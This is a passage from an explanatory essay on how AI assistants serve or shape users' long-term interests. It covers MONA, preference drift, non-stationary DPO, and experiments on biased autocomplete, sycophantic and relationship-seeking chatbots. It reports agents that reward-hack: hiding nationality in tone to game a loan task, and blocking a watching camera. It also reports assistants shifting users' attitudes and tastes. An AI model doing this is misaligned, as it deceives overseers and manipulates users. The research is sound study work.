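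- In a loan task, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
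- In a grid world, a simple agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough planning horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The tasks are small, and the researchers designed them to make this kind of cheating possible. The results still show that single-step training can produce sensible behaviour over several steps if the approval for each step is based on its likely later effects.

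### Whose forecast?

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the agent's. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to a perfect forecast. The fully short-sighted agent did the task less reliably as the errors grew. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without cheating, even with large errors, but letting it plan too far ahead brought the cheating back.

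In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect forecast with one that a program had learned from examples. In the original project's data, a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with MONA and perfect approval did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, Heath saw no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, which may explain much of the failure. The result shows that an agent can avoid cheating simply because it isn't competent, but not that learned approval is useless.

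Random errors are also less harmful than the student's. She believes that a solution and a hint teach equally well, so she errs in the same direction every evening. Suppose the immediate reward is 2 for a solution and 1 for a hint. A teacher forecasts that the solution will later set her back by 3 and that the hint will help her by 2, while the student expects both to have the same later effect.

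| Reply | Immediate reward | Total with the teacher's forecast | Total with the student's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solution | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Hint | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

MONA trains the assistant to give hints when the teacher oversees it and solutions when the student does. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't fix single-step problems such as flattery, where one reply earns more approval than it deserves. A finished solution that the student overrates is one such problem.

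Showing the overseer the outcome would correct her forecast, and Liang and colleagues propose hindsight ratings for this. But Farquhar and colleagues found that feedback from outcomes can undo the benefits of MONA. In a version of the loan task, they based the approval for each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because doing so led to better-scoring decisions. Feedback from outcomes therefore helps against misleading replies but can reward misleading strategies, and the reverse is true of feedback from forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts for future systems with superhuman abilities, combined with other methods for single-step problems. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

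An overseer can use other people's foresight, for instance by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market in which people bet on how useful an action will be. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the price without explaining why. The overseer would then reward a trick they didn't understand.

Relying on an overseer's foresight has a drawback even when the overseer is wise. Against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would rarely, if ever, find such a move, since no human overseer would have foreseen its value. An assistant trained this way might likewise miss an unfamiliar study method that would suit the student better than anything her teacher knows.

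### How much foresight does a user need to steer an algorithm?

A user can also use her foresight to choose what she responds to, so that a program learning from her behaviour learns the right thing. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, as in that of Kleinberg and colleagues, her thoughtful self decides whether to engage with an item and her impulsive self decides for how long.

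In Shirali's model, an algorithm chooses recommendations to maximise engagement. It can recommend a tempting item, which holds everyone's attention longer, or a plainer one. Some users benefit more from the plain item, and the rest from the tempting one. The algorithm starts with an estimate of how common each type of user is, and updates it each time someone accepts or ignores a recommendation. Shirali treats this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side moves first and the other adapts. The users move first by committing to a rule for what they will accept, and the algorithm then responds in whatever way maximises engagement.

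The algorithm's best strategy turns out to be a *linear classifier*, which works like a weighted vote. Each type of user gets a weight h, and the algorithm recommends the tempting item if the sum of λh over all types is at least zero, where λ is the probability it gives to that type. The sign of h is the sign of

(chance of accepting the tempting item × time spent on it) − (chance of accepting the plain item × time spent on it).

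If the algorithm considers only the next item, h equals this difference. Suppose people spend 10 minutes on the tempting item and 5 on the plain one. Users who prefer the tempting item accept both, so their weight is 10 − 5 = 5. Users who prefer the plain item can change their weight from 5 to −5 by refusing the tempting one. If they make up 30% of the population, the vote is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, and the algorithm still opens with the tempting item. If they make up 80%, it opens with the plain item, and they lose nothing by their policy because they never have to refuse.

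A user in the minority has to pay for her influence. Say the tempting item is worth 8 to her and the plain one 10. If she accepts whatever comes, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses the tempting item, she gets nothing on that occasion, but the algorithm learns her type and shows her the plain item from then on. With discount factor γ, refusing is better if

γ × 10/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

which requires γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead she considers. Her horizon has to exceed

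(value of the plain item)/(value of the plain item − value of the tempting item) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps.

A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time. Over 100 recommendations she gets 800, compared with 990 for a far-sighted user who refuses once. Her loss grows for as long as she uses the service, while the far-sighted user's loss stays fixed. Nothing in her behaviour prompts the algorithm to change, because she behaves exactly like someone who prefers the tempting item.

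A *costly signal* makes steering easier. Suppose she can press a "not for me" button, which takes 1 unit of effort, and still accept the tempting item almost half the time. If she accepted it more often, an algorithm that gets 10 minutes from the tempting item and 5 from the plain one would keep recommending the tempting one even if her type were known. With the button, her first step is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to give up the tempting item entirely to show that she doesn't want more of it.

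Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep patients talking by validating their feelings, but delay their progress. A patient could in principle teach it not to do this by turning down such conversations, but only if she looks far enough ahead to take the benefit of better ones into account.

The model assumes that users know how much each item benefits them and that the algorithm is given how each type of user behaves. It therefore covers users who undervalue the future but not users who misjudge it. If the student thought finished solutions were worth 10 to her and hints 8, she would press the button on the hints.

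### What developers say their assistants should do

Developers can tell an assistant to consider more than the immediate request, instead of relying on users to direct it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for some tasks, but says it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve might not endorse having Claude write it all for her. This is close to Christiano's distinction, although the constitution applies it to a judgement that Claude has to make during a conversation.

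The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allows the assistant to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", and contrasts this with a sycophant who agrees to everything. OpenAI has revised the document repeatedly, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it has evolved substantially since 2024.

What a user would endorse after long reflection can conflict with her best interests. Leaving homework to an assistant might be bad for a student by most people's standards, yet she might still endorse it on reflection because she would rather spend her time on music. Relying on what she would endorse leaves the choice to her values, but the assistant has to guess what she would conclude. Her best interests are easier to judge without knowing her, but an assistant that relies on them is more likely to be accused of paternalism.

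Neither statement guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" and has published a set of tests that measure how well its models follow it. Such tests can show whether a model pushes back in the cases the testers wrote, but no one can tell whether it pushes back at the right times without knowing what the users in those cases really wanted.

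### When the user lacks foresight

An assistant can warn a user about consequences she has misjudged, but she may rate an unwelcome warning lower than a finished solution. Training on her approval alone could therefore remove warnings that would make her approval more reliable, so the developer needs a reason other than her approval to keep them.

If the student's problem is temptation, an assistant can ask her on Sunday how it should reply to her on Monday. A signal that takes time or effort to send could serve a similar purpose on Monday, but only if she is still thoughtful enough to use it when the finished solution is one click away.

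If she is simply impatient, she would approve of the solution even after years of thought, so an act-based assistant gives it to her.

The hardest case is a user who can't foresee the consequences, even when they are explained, because they are too complicated or uncertain. A teacher, a developer or the assistant itself then has to forecast for her. Forecasting her exam mark requires only knowledge of how people learn. But to use that forecast to approve a hint or a solution, the forecaster also has to decide how much the mark matters to her, which she has not been able to express by judging the next step herself.

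## How do users' preferences change, and how much do assistants change them?

Using a forecast of the student's exam mark requires knowing how much the mark matters to her, and that may change between January and June. The methods so far mostly assume that her preferences stay the same while an observer collects evidence about them. Suppose she picks the hint over the finished solution on 8 evenings out of 20 in January, but on only 4 out of 20 in April. Her preferences may have changed, and the assistant may or may not have caused the change.

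### Four explanations for the same record

The gap in her record could be *random variation*. Someone who always has a 30% chance of picking the hint would produce a gap at least this large more than a fifth of the time. It could also reflect a *change of circumstances*. If she has three other exams to prepare for in April, she doesn't have time for a hint, even though her preferences among whole courses of events haven't changed.

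Or her preferences may have changed. She may have discovered music and lost interest in mathematics, which would have happened with a different assistant or without one. Or months of instant solutions may have made struggling with a problem unpleasant for her, in which case the assistant has *induced* the change.

| Explanation | Study design that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question twice within minutes, and again weeks later |
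| Change of circumstances | Fix the relevant facts in the question, or record how they change |
| Drift that would have happened anyway | Follow a control group without the assistant |
| Induced preference change | Assign different assistant behaviour at random |

Asking people the same question twice within minutes shows how much their answers vary because of noise. If 15% of answers change within minutes and 25% change after three months, noise alone doesn't explain the extra ten percentage points.

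A control group shows what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose 40% of students in each of two groups say they would rather work a problem out than read the solution, and this share later falls to 20% in the group with the assistant and 32% in the group without it. If a researcher assigned the students to these groups at random, about 8 points of the 20-point fall in the assistant group would have happened anyway, and about 12 are due to the assistant. Without random assignment, the students who chose to use the assistant might already have been losing interest in working problems out.

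Even those 12 points may not reflect a change in preferences. An assistant can also change its user's circumstances, for example by weakening her algebra, which makes a hint less useful to her than it was in January. To distinguish this from a change in what she wants, a researcher would have to ask what she would choose if she could still do the algebra.

### How steady are people's answers?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to study how much people's moral preferences vary. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could complete up to five sessions over two weeks. Six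 pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them.

The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

Fixed preferences could produce figures like these. Under the noisy-choice rule from earlier, someone who values one option 2.75 points above another picks the worse one 6% of the time, and 20% of the time if the gap is 1.4 points. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just noise, partly because people were less stable on pairs they found difficult. But the noisy-choice rule also predicts less stability on difficult pairs, since their options are close in value.

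The effect of time is better evidence of change, because noise alone would make a participant's answers differ equally often whether two sessions were three days apart or twelve. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. So most of the instability over two weeks doesn't look like steady movement in one direction. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

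They also divided participants by whether their answers and fitted models were more stable than the median. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the effects of fatigue and follow a considered change of mind, but the choices look the same in both cases.

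Another 55 people gave unstable answers but had fairly stable fitted models, as one would expect from noise around a fixed preference. The largest group, of 153 people, was unstable on both measures, and the weights they seemed to give to different facts shifted considerably between sessions. Some of this shift may come from the method, because 60 noisy answers is a small sample for estimating eight weights.

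This instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on a participant's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. When GPT-2, an older language model, was trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did.

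Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that a person gives at random. Drift would add errors that grow with time since training. For the least stable group, errors did grow with the number of questions since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. For models trained on the second session, the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

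Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and suggest that developers also ask people for their reasons. The student could say in April whether she was short of time or had stopped caring about mathematics, but she is less likely to know whether the assistant caused the change.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Standard training treats comparisons from last year and from yesterday as equally informative. If preferences have changed since, the old comparisons act like errors in the data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO).

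DPO trains an assistant on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. It treats the assistant's own probabilities as a reward for each reply y in conversation x:

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the assistant now gives the reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training. A reply that has become more likely has a higher implied reward. The number τ controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The per-conversation constant c(x) again cancels when comparing replies within a conversation. As with a reward model, training minimises the sum of −log P over the recorded picks, with P given by the Bradley-Terry rule.

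The version by Son and colleagues, *non-stationary DPO*, minimises a weighted sum instead. If T is the present step and t is when someone made the comparison, its term becomes

−γ^(T − t − 1) log P,

with γ between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting applied to the past. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from the previous step counts in full, one from 50 steps before that counts for 8%, and one from 100 steps before for 0.6%.

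If a user makes the same comparison at each of 100 steps and reverses her preference after step 80, ordinary DPO gives her new preference 20% of the weight and so keeps favouring the old one. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps have 65% of the weight, so the method favours the new preference. With γ = 0.9 they have 88%, but the method then relies on fewer comparisons, so a run of careless answers could distort the result more easily.

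Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on simulated drift. In one test, they labeled comparisons with one reward model up to a certain date and a different one afterwards, then trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on the labeled comparisons. When the two reward models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO predicted current preferences up to 20% more accurately than methods that ignored time. In another test, opinions gradually shifted from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt without changing the weights made little difference. When preferences didn't drift, non-stationary DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

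In a simplified setting, Son and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect learning shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. This is weaker than the standard n^(−1/2) guarantee for fixed preferences, so halving the guaranteed loss takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The γ in their theorem also depends on how much preferences can drift, which a developer would rarely know. In some of their experiments, they set γ using the date of the change, which they had chosen themselves.

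Non-stationary DPO weights each comparison only by its age, so it doesn't account for why a preference changed. Three students might all prefer hints in January and solutions in April, one because she took a part-time job, another because she lost interest in mathematics, as she would have regardless of the assistant, and the third because her assistant kept sparing her effort until she no longer tolerated it. If their comparisons and dates are the same, the method trains the same assistant for all three.

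For the third student, this could reinforce the change. The retrained assistant offers solutions more readily, she becomes less willing to put in effort, and her new comparisons favour solutions even more strongly. At γ = 0.95 per evening, a comparison from January loses more than 95% of its weight within sixty evenings, so the evidence that she once wanted something else has almost no influence by the time a developer might want to consult it.

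The method is still useful when recent preferences are the right ones to serve. Keswani and colleagues say that reweighting may suit legitimate changes, while noise-tolerant methods suit random ones. To choose between them, a developer must know which kind of change occurred.

### Beliefs, attitudes, habits and tastes

An assistant can change a user's choices without changing her preferences. It might change a *belief*, such as whether she learns as much from reading a solution as from producing one. It might change an *attitude*, meaning a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as schools setting homework. It might also create a *habit*, so that she opens the assistant at nine without deciding to, or change a *taste*, which is how much she enjoys an experience and so part of her short-run utility.

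These changes differ in what would reverse them. Accurate information can correct a false belief and change an attitude that depends on it. A habit may persist even after the user decides it is bad for her. If her tastes have changed, her choices may stay different even when she is fully informed and thinking carefully, so an assistant that serves her current preferences would have no reason to change her tastes back.

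### Writing with a biased assistant

The clearest experiments on attitudes involve writing with an assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

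*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions favouring testing from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and could accept them by pressing a key. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help.

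Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Reading the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the information in the arguments can't account for the whole shift. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

The other experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group didn't. Ordinary drift or events in the news would have affected both groups, so they can't explain the difference.

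Most participants who received biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them of the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards didn't reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman told reporters, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This suggests that disclosing an assistant's influence may not be enough to correct it.

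The experiments don't show what caused the shift. Participants may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or inferred their attitudes from it. Or they may just have recalled the assistant's arguments more easily when they filled in the survey, in which case the effect might fade quickly. Dolan reports that the researchers measured only short-term effects, so it isn't known whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

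An assistant can also alter judgements that have little to do with preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased algorithm. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The study finds that working with the algorithm increased people's own bias in judging faces, but this doesn't mean that their preferences changed.

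### Three weeks of agreement

People tend to rate flattering replies more highly, but those ratings don't show how repeated flattery affects them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group without AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support could do harm.

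Participants who used the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one. They scored 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result is weaker evidence than one they had set out to test.

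One of the study's main measures was whether people would rather take personal problems to the assistant or to friends and family. Participants generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants didn't spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

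Lower satisfaction might mean that people had come to enjoy their friends' company less, which would be a change of taste. Or they might have enjoyed it as much as before but judged it by a higher standard, like the dog trainers whose ratings depended on what the dog had done earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues favour an explanation based on comparison. People were less satisfied where the assistant came closer to matching other people at making them feel understood, and this statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. This part of the evidence is only correlational, because the study randomly assigned the assistants, not how understood people felt.

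The friendships themselves may also have suffered. The sycophantic assistant gave more self-focused advice than the other assistants, and following it could make a conversation with a friend less pleasant without making it shorter. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more, which counts against the idea that the advice harmed friendships by making people blame their friends.

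The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results compare assistants only with each other. They show the effect of adding affirmation to an assistant, but not of having an assistant at all.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience (the pleasure it gives) from *wanting* it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep pursuing things they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this can happen with an AI that tries to form a relationship with its user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

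The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity to make a certain behaviour stronger or weaker. Here the behaviour included expressing emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences, and confiding in the user. The vector's strength ranged from −1 for the coldest version of the model to +1 for the most relationship-seeking. It gave the researchers finer control than written instructions, and participants couldn't easily override it.

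In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and to rate each conversation from 0 to 100. At first, they rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage.

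A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations would therefore have chosen the version that people still preferred a month later, but would have greatly overestimated how much they preferred it. Kirk and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the short-term preferences that developers typically use in training.

Signs of attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. On average over the month, this sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mainly because of the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. That part of the rise looks like a response to changed circumstances. But sadness rose faster with more relationship-seeking versions, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit on the dial. This is the evidence that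 the model's behaviour caused attachment to grow, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

Over the same period, people felt less understood by the model and less connected to it, and the decline was faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. They also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, despite the lack of benefit to their psychological health.

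The topic of conversation also mattered. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some people to talk about personal matters and others about politics. They measured reliance by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they used its advice. Reliance was 7 points higher with personal topics in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a habit forming, although the data are self-reported.

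Return visits are a doubtful sign of utility because people may come back out of habit. They would be even less reliable if people also came back because they wanted to, without liking the experience.

### How large are the effects, and do they last?

The effects are modest on average. As a share of each scale's full range, biased writing suggestions moved attitudes by about 12%, relationship-seeking behaviour raised sadness at parting by 6%, and sycophancy lowered satisfaction with other people by 3%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a point doesn't mean the same thing on each scale.

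Ordinary products might have smaller effects, since the researchers designed some of these assistants to be one-sided or uncritical. But Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 would score 0.28 on their scale of relationship-seeking, and they found that moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be in the range that produces attachment.

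A small average change can also result from large effects on a few people. A fall of 0.19 points could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten dropped by almost two points. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether their main results were stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no sign of this. Even a small average effect could matter if hundreds of millions of people use such assistants.

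None of these experiments exposed people to an assistant for more than about a month. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. Denton and colleagues also raise the possibility that users unconsciously adopt an assistant's beliefs. Measuring how far such changes go would require much longer trials.

The evidence that assistants can shift attitudes in the short term is fairly strong, but the evidence that they change tastes is weaker. The best example of a change in taste is probably the declining appeal of the warm assistants, because people rated the same kind of conversation differently after repeated exposure. But what changed was how much they liked the assistant itself, which falls far short of showing that an assistant changed what people want from their friendships, work or education.

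Changes of this size are also hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A developer with millions of users could easily run one and learn how much a new version shifts people on average. The student's assistant has only her record, in which such a shift would be hard to distinguish from careless answers or a busy month. Nobody can observe how she would have spent the same spring with a different assistant, so any estimate of how much this one has changed her must come largely from experiments on other people.

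## What objective avoids rewarding an assistant for changing its user's tastes?

Even a developer who knew exactly how an assistant changes its user's tastes would have to decide whether it should serve the user's earlier tastes or her current ones. An assistant rewarded for satisfying whatever she wants at each moment can get more reward by making her want things that are easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically and compare eight objectives a developer might choose.

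### When the reward function can change

The usual model of a program that acts over time is a *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) replaces the fixed reward function with a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each condition θ the user may be in. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s, with the user in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′. An action can therefore change both the user's situation and how she judges it.

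Carroll and colleagues call θ a *cognitive state* because it covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes, and current reward-learning methods can't separate the three cleanly. In the following hypothetical example, only taste changes.

An assistant and its user have a three-turn conversation. A plain reply is always worth 5 to her. A flattering reply is worth 4 at first, but it gives her a lasting taste for flattery that makes later flattering replies worth 9. Three plain replies total 15 by either taste. Three flattering replies total 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 by the taste she has at each turn, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 by her initial taste, and 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 by her final taste.

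Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every taste the user could come to have. This case is ambiguous because plain replies are best by her initial taste and flattery is best by the acquired one. Treating her taste as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the developer must then choose a single reward for flattering someone who likes flattery. Choosing 9 means judging by her current taste, and choosing 4 means judging by her initial one.

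### Eight objectives

The table applies the paper's eight objectives to the example, assuming that her taste wouldn't change without flattery. Some of the objectives need inaction as a baseline, and the table treats a plain reply as inaction.

| Objective | Taste that judges each turn | Plain against flattery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at that turn | 15 to 22 | Flattery |
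| Final reward | The one she ends with | 15 to 27 | Flattery |
| Initial reward | The one she started with | 15 to 12 | Plain |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had under inaction | 15 to 12 | Plain |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has at that turn, with no influence allowed | 15, flattery excluded | Plain |
| Myopic reward | The present one, for one turn only | 5 to 4 | Plain |
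| Privileged reward | One that the developer picks | 15 to 12, or 15 to 27 | Depends on his pick |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could have | 15 to 12, and 15 to 27 | Plain |

*Real-time reward* judges each moment by the taste the user has at that moment, which seems natural because she is the one living through it. Recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's taste when she clicks. But the objective compares numbers from different tastes, and the per-situation constant becomes an unknown amount for each taste. If every reply were worth 5 points less to her once she had acquired the taste, her choices would stay the same, but three flattering replies would total 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and the objective would favour plain ones.

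Maximizing real-time reward can even favour a change that the user would oppose both before and after it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0 by the user's initial taste. By the taste that influence produces, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction either way, but the objective favours influence because it scores 20 by the new taste, while inaction scores 5 by the initial one.

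*Final reward* gives the assistant the most freedom to influence her because it ignores the taste she started with. It favours flattery even in a one-turn conversation, since she would judge the reply by her new taste and value it at 9. Carroll and colleagues liken it to standard training on human feedback, in which raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness if the assistant has changed the person giving them.

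*Initial reward* scores flattery poorly only because she started out preferring plain replies. If she had already loved flattery when she installed the assistant, the objective would favour flattering her indefinitely, and steering her back to it if she began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining on her current preferences may not help, because if the assistant has preserved her taste for flattery, she will keep asking for it.

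Rewarding an assistant according to its user's initial tastes is meant to respect those tastes, but it can also lead the assistant to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Every further year of poetry counts as a success by his original ambition, so the assistant keeps him writing while he is miserable.

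*Natural shifts reward* allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can favour influence when such a change was only possible. Suppose that without flattery, she had a probability q of acquiring the taste by the second turn. A flattering reply at that turn is then worth 4(1 − q) + 9q = 4 + 5q, which exceeds 5 when q is above 0.2. If q were 0.3, the assistant would flatter her and raise her chance of acquiring the taste from 30% to 100%.

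*Constrained real-time reward* avoids rewarding an assistant for changing its user's tastes by requiring those tastes to develop exactly as they would have if the assistant had done nothing. This also rules out changes the user would welcome, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the assistant nothing to do.

*Privileged reward* scores everything by one taste that the developer considers correct, such as what the user would want on reflection. It works if the developer picks the right taste, but identifying that taste was the original problem. It can also move the user away from the chosen taste, as it would if the developer chose the poet's ambition.

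Carroll and colleagues propose *ParetoUD*, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every taste the user could have. Among those policies, it discards any that another matches or beats under every taste and beats under at least one. It resembles the multi-self Pareto criterion for fixed tastes, except that it also counts tastes that only the assistant's influence would create. Its advantage is that it doesn't require comparing scores under one taste with scores under another.

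What ParetoUD permits depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If inaction means giving plain replies, ParetoUD rules out flattery, which scores 12 by the user's initial taste, while plain replies score 15. If inaction means having no assistant, and this is worth 0, flattery is better than inaction by both tastes (12 and 27). Plain replies (15 and 15) don't beat flattery by both, so ParetoUD permits either. Where tastes conflict sharply, ParetoUD may instead be too strict and permit only inaction.

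### What the horizon does and does not prevent

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of turns over which training adds up rewards. Under real-time reward, flattery over H turns totals 4 + 9(H − 1) and plain replies total 5H, a difference of 4H − 5. Flattery therefore has the higher total unless the horizon is a single turn.

This seems to favour a short horizon, which Carroll and colleagues say can help in two ways. Some changes take many turns to bring about, so an assistant trained over fewer turns can't learn to produce them. Other changes reduce reward at first and increase it only later. Suppose the opening flattery offended the user so badly that it was worth −95. The acquired taste would still make up this loss at 4 points a turn, and flattery would earn more total reward over 27 turns or more.

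Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions, where actions have predictable consequences and the change to the user is irreversible. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the user, however much reward is lost at first.

A short horizon doesn't prevent influence that raises the reward immediately. If the first flattering reply were worth 6 and a plain reply 5, a one-turn objective would favor flattery, and the user's taste would still change. A longer horizon can even be safer. Suppose the user loses trust in the assistant after the flattering reply, so every later reply is worth 3. Over three turns, flattery totals 12 and plain replies total 15. Clickbait works similarly, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube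 explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. But they warn that lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait could let a system discover how to make people addicted.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. Suppose a developer trains a program to predict users' approval of a whole conversation, has the assistant use that prediction to pick each reply, and retrains the program regularly. Early versions of the assistant mostly reply plainly. In the few conversations that open with flattery, users come to like it, later replies flatter them too, and total approval is 22. The retrained program therefore predicts more approval when a conversation opens with flattery, so the next version of the assistant opens with flattery. Although the assistant picks only one reply at a time, Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate predictions, this procedure converges on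 the policy that long-horizon training would find.

### Do trained systems act on the incentive?

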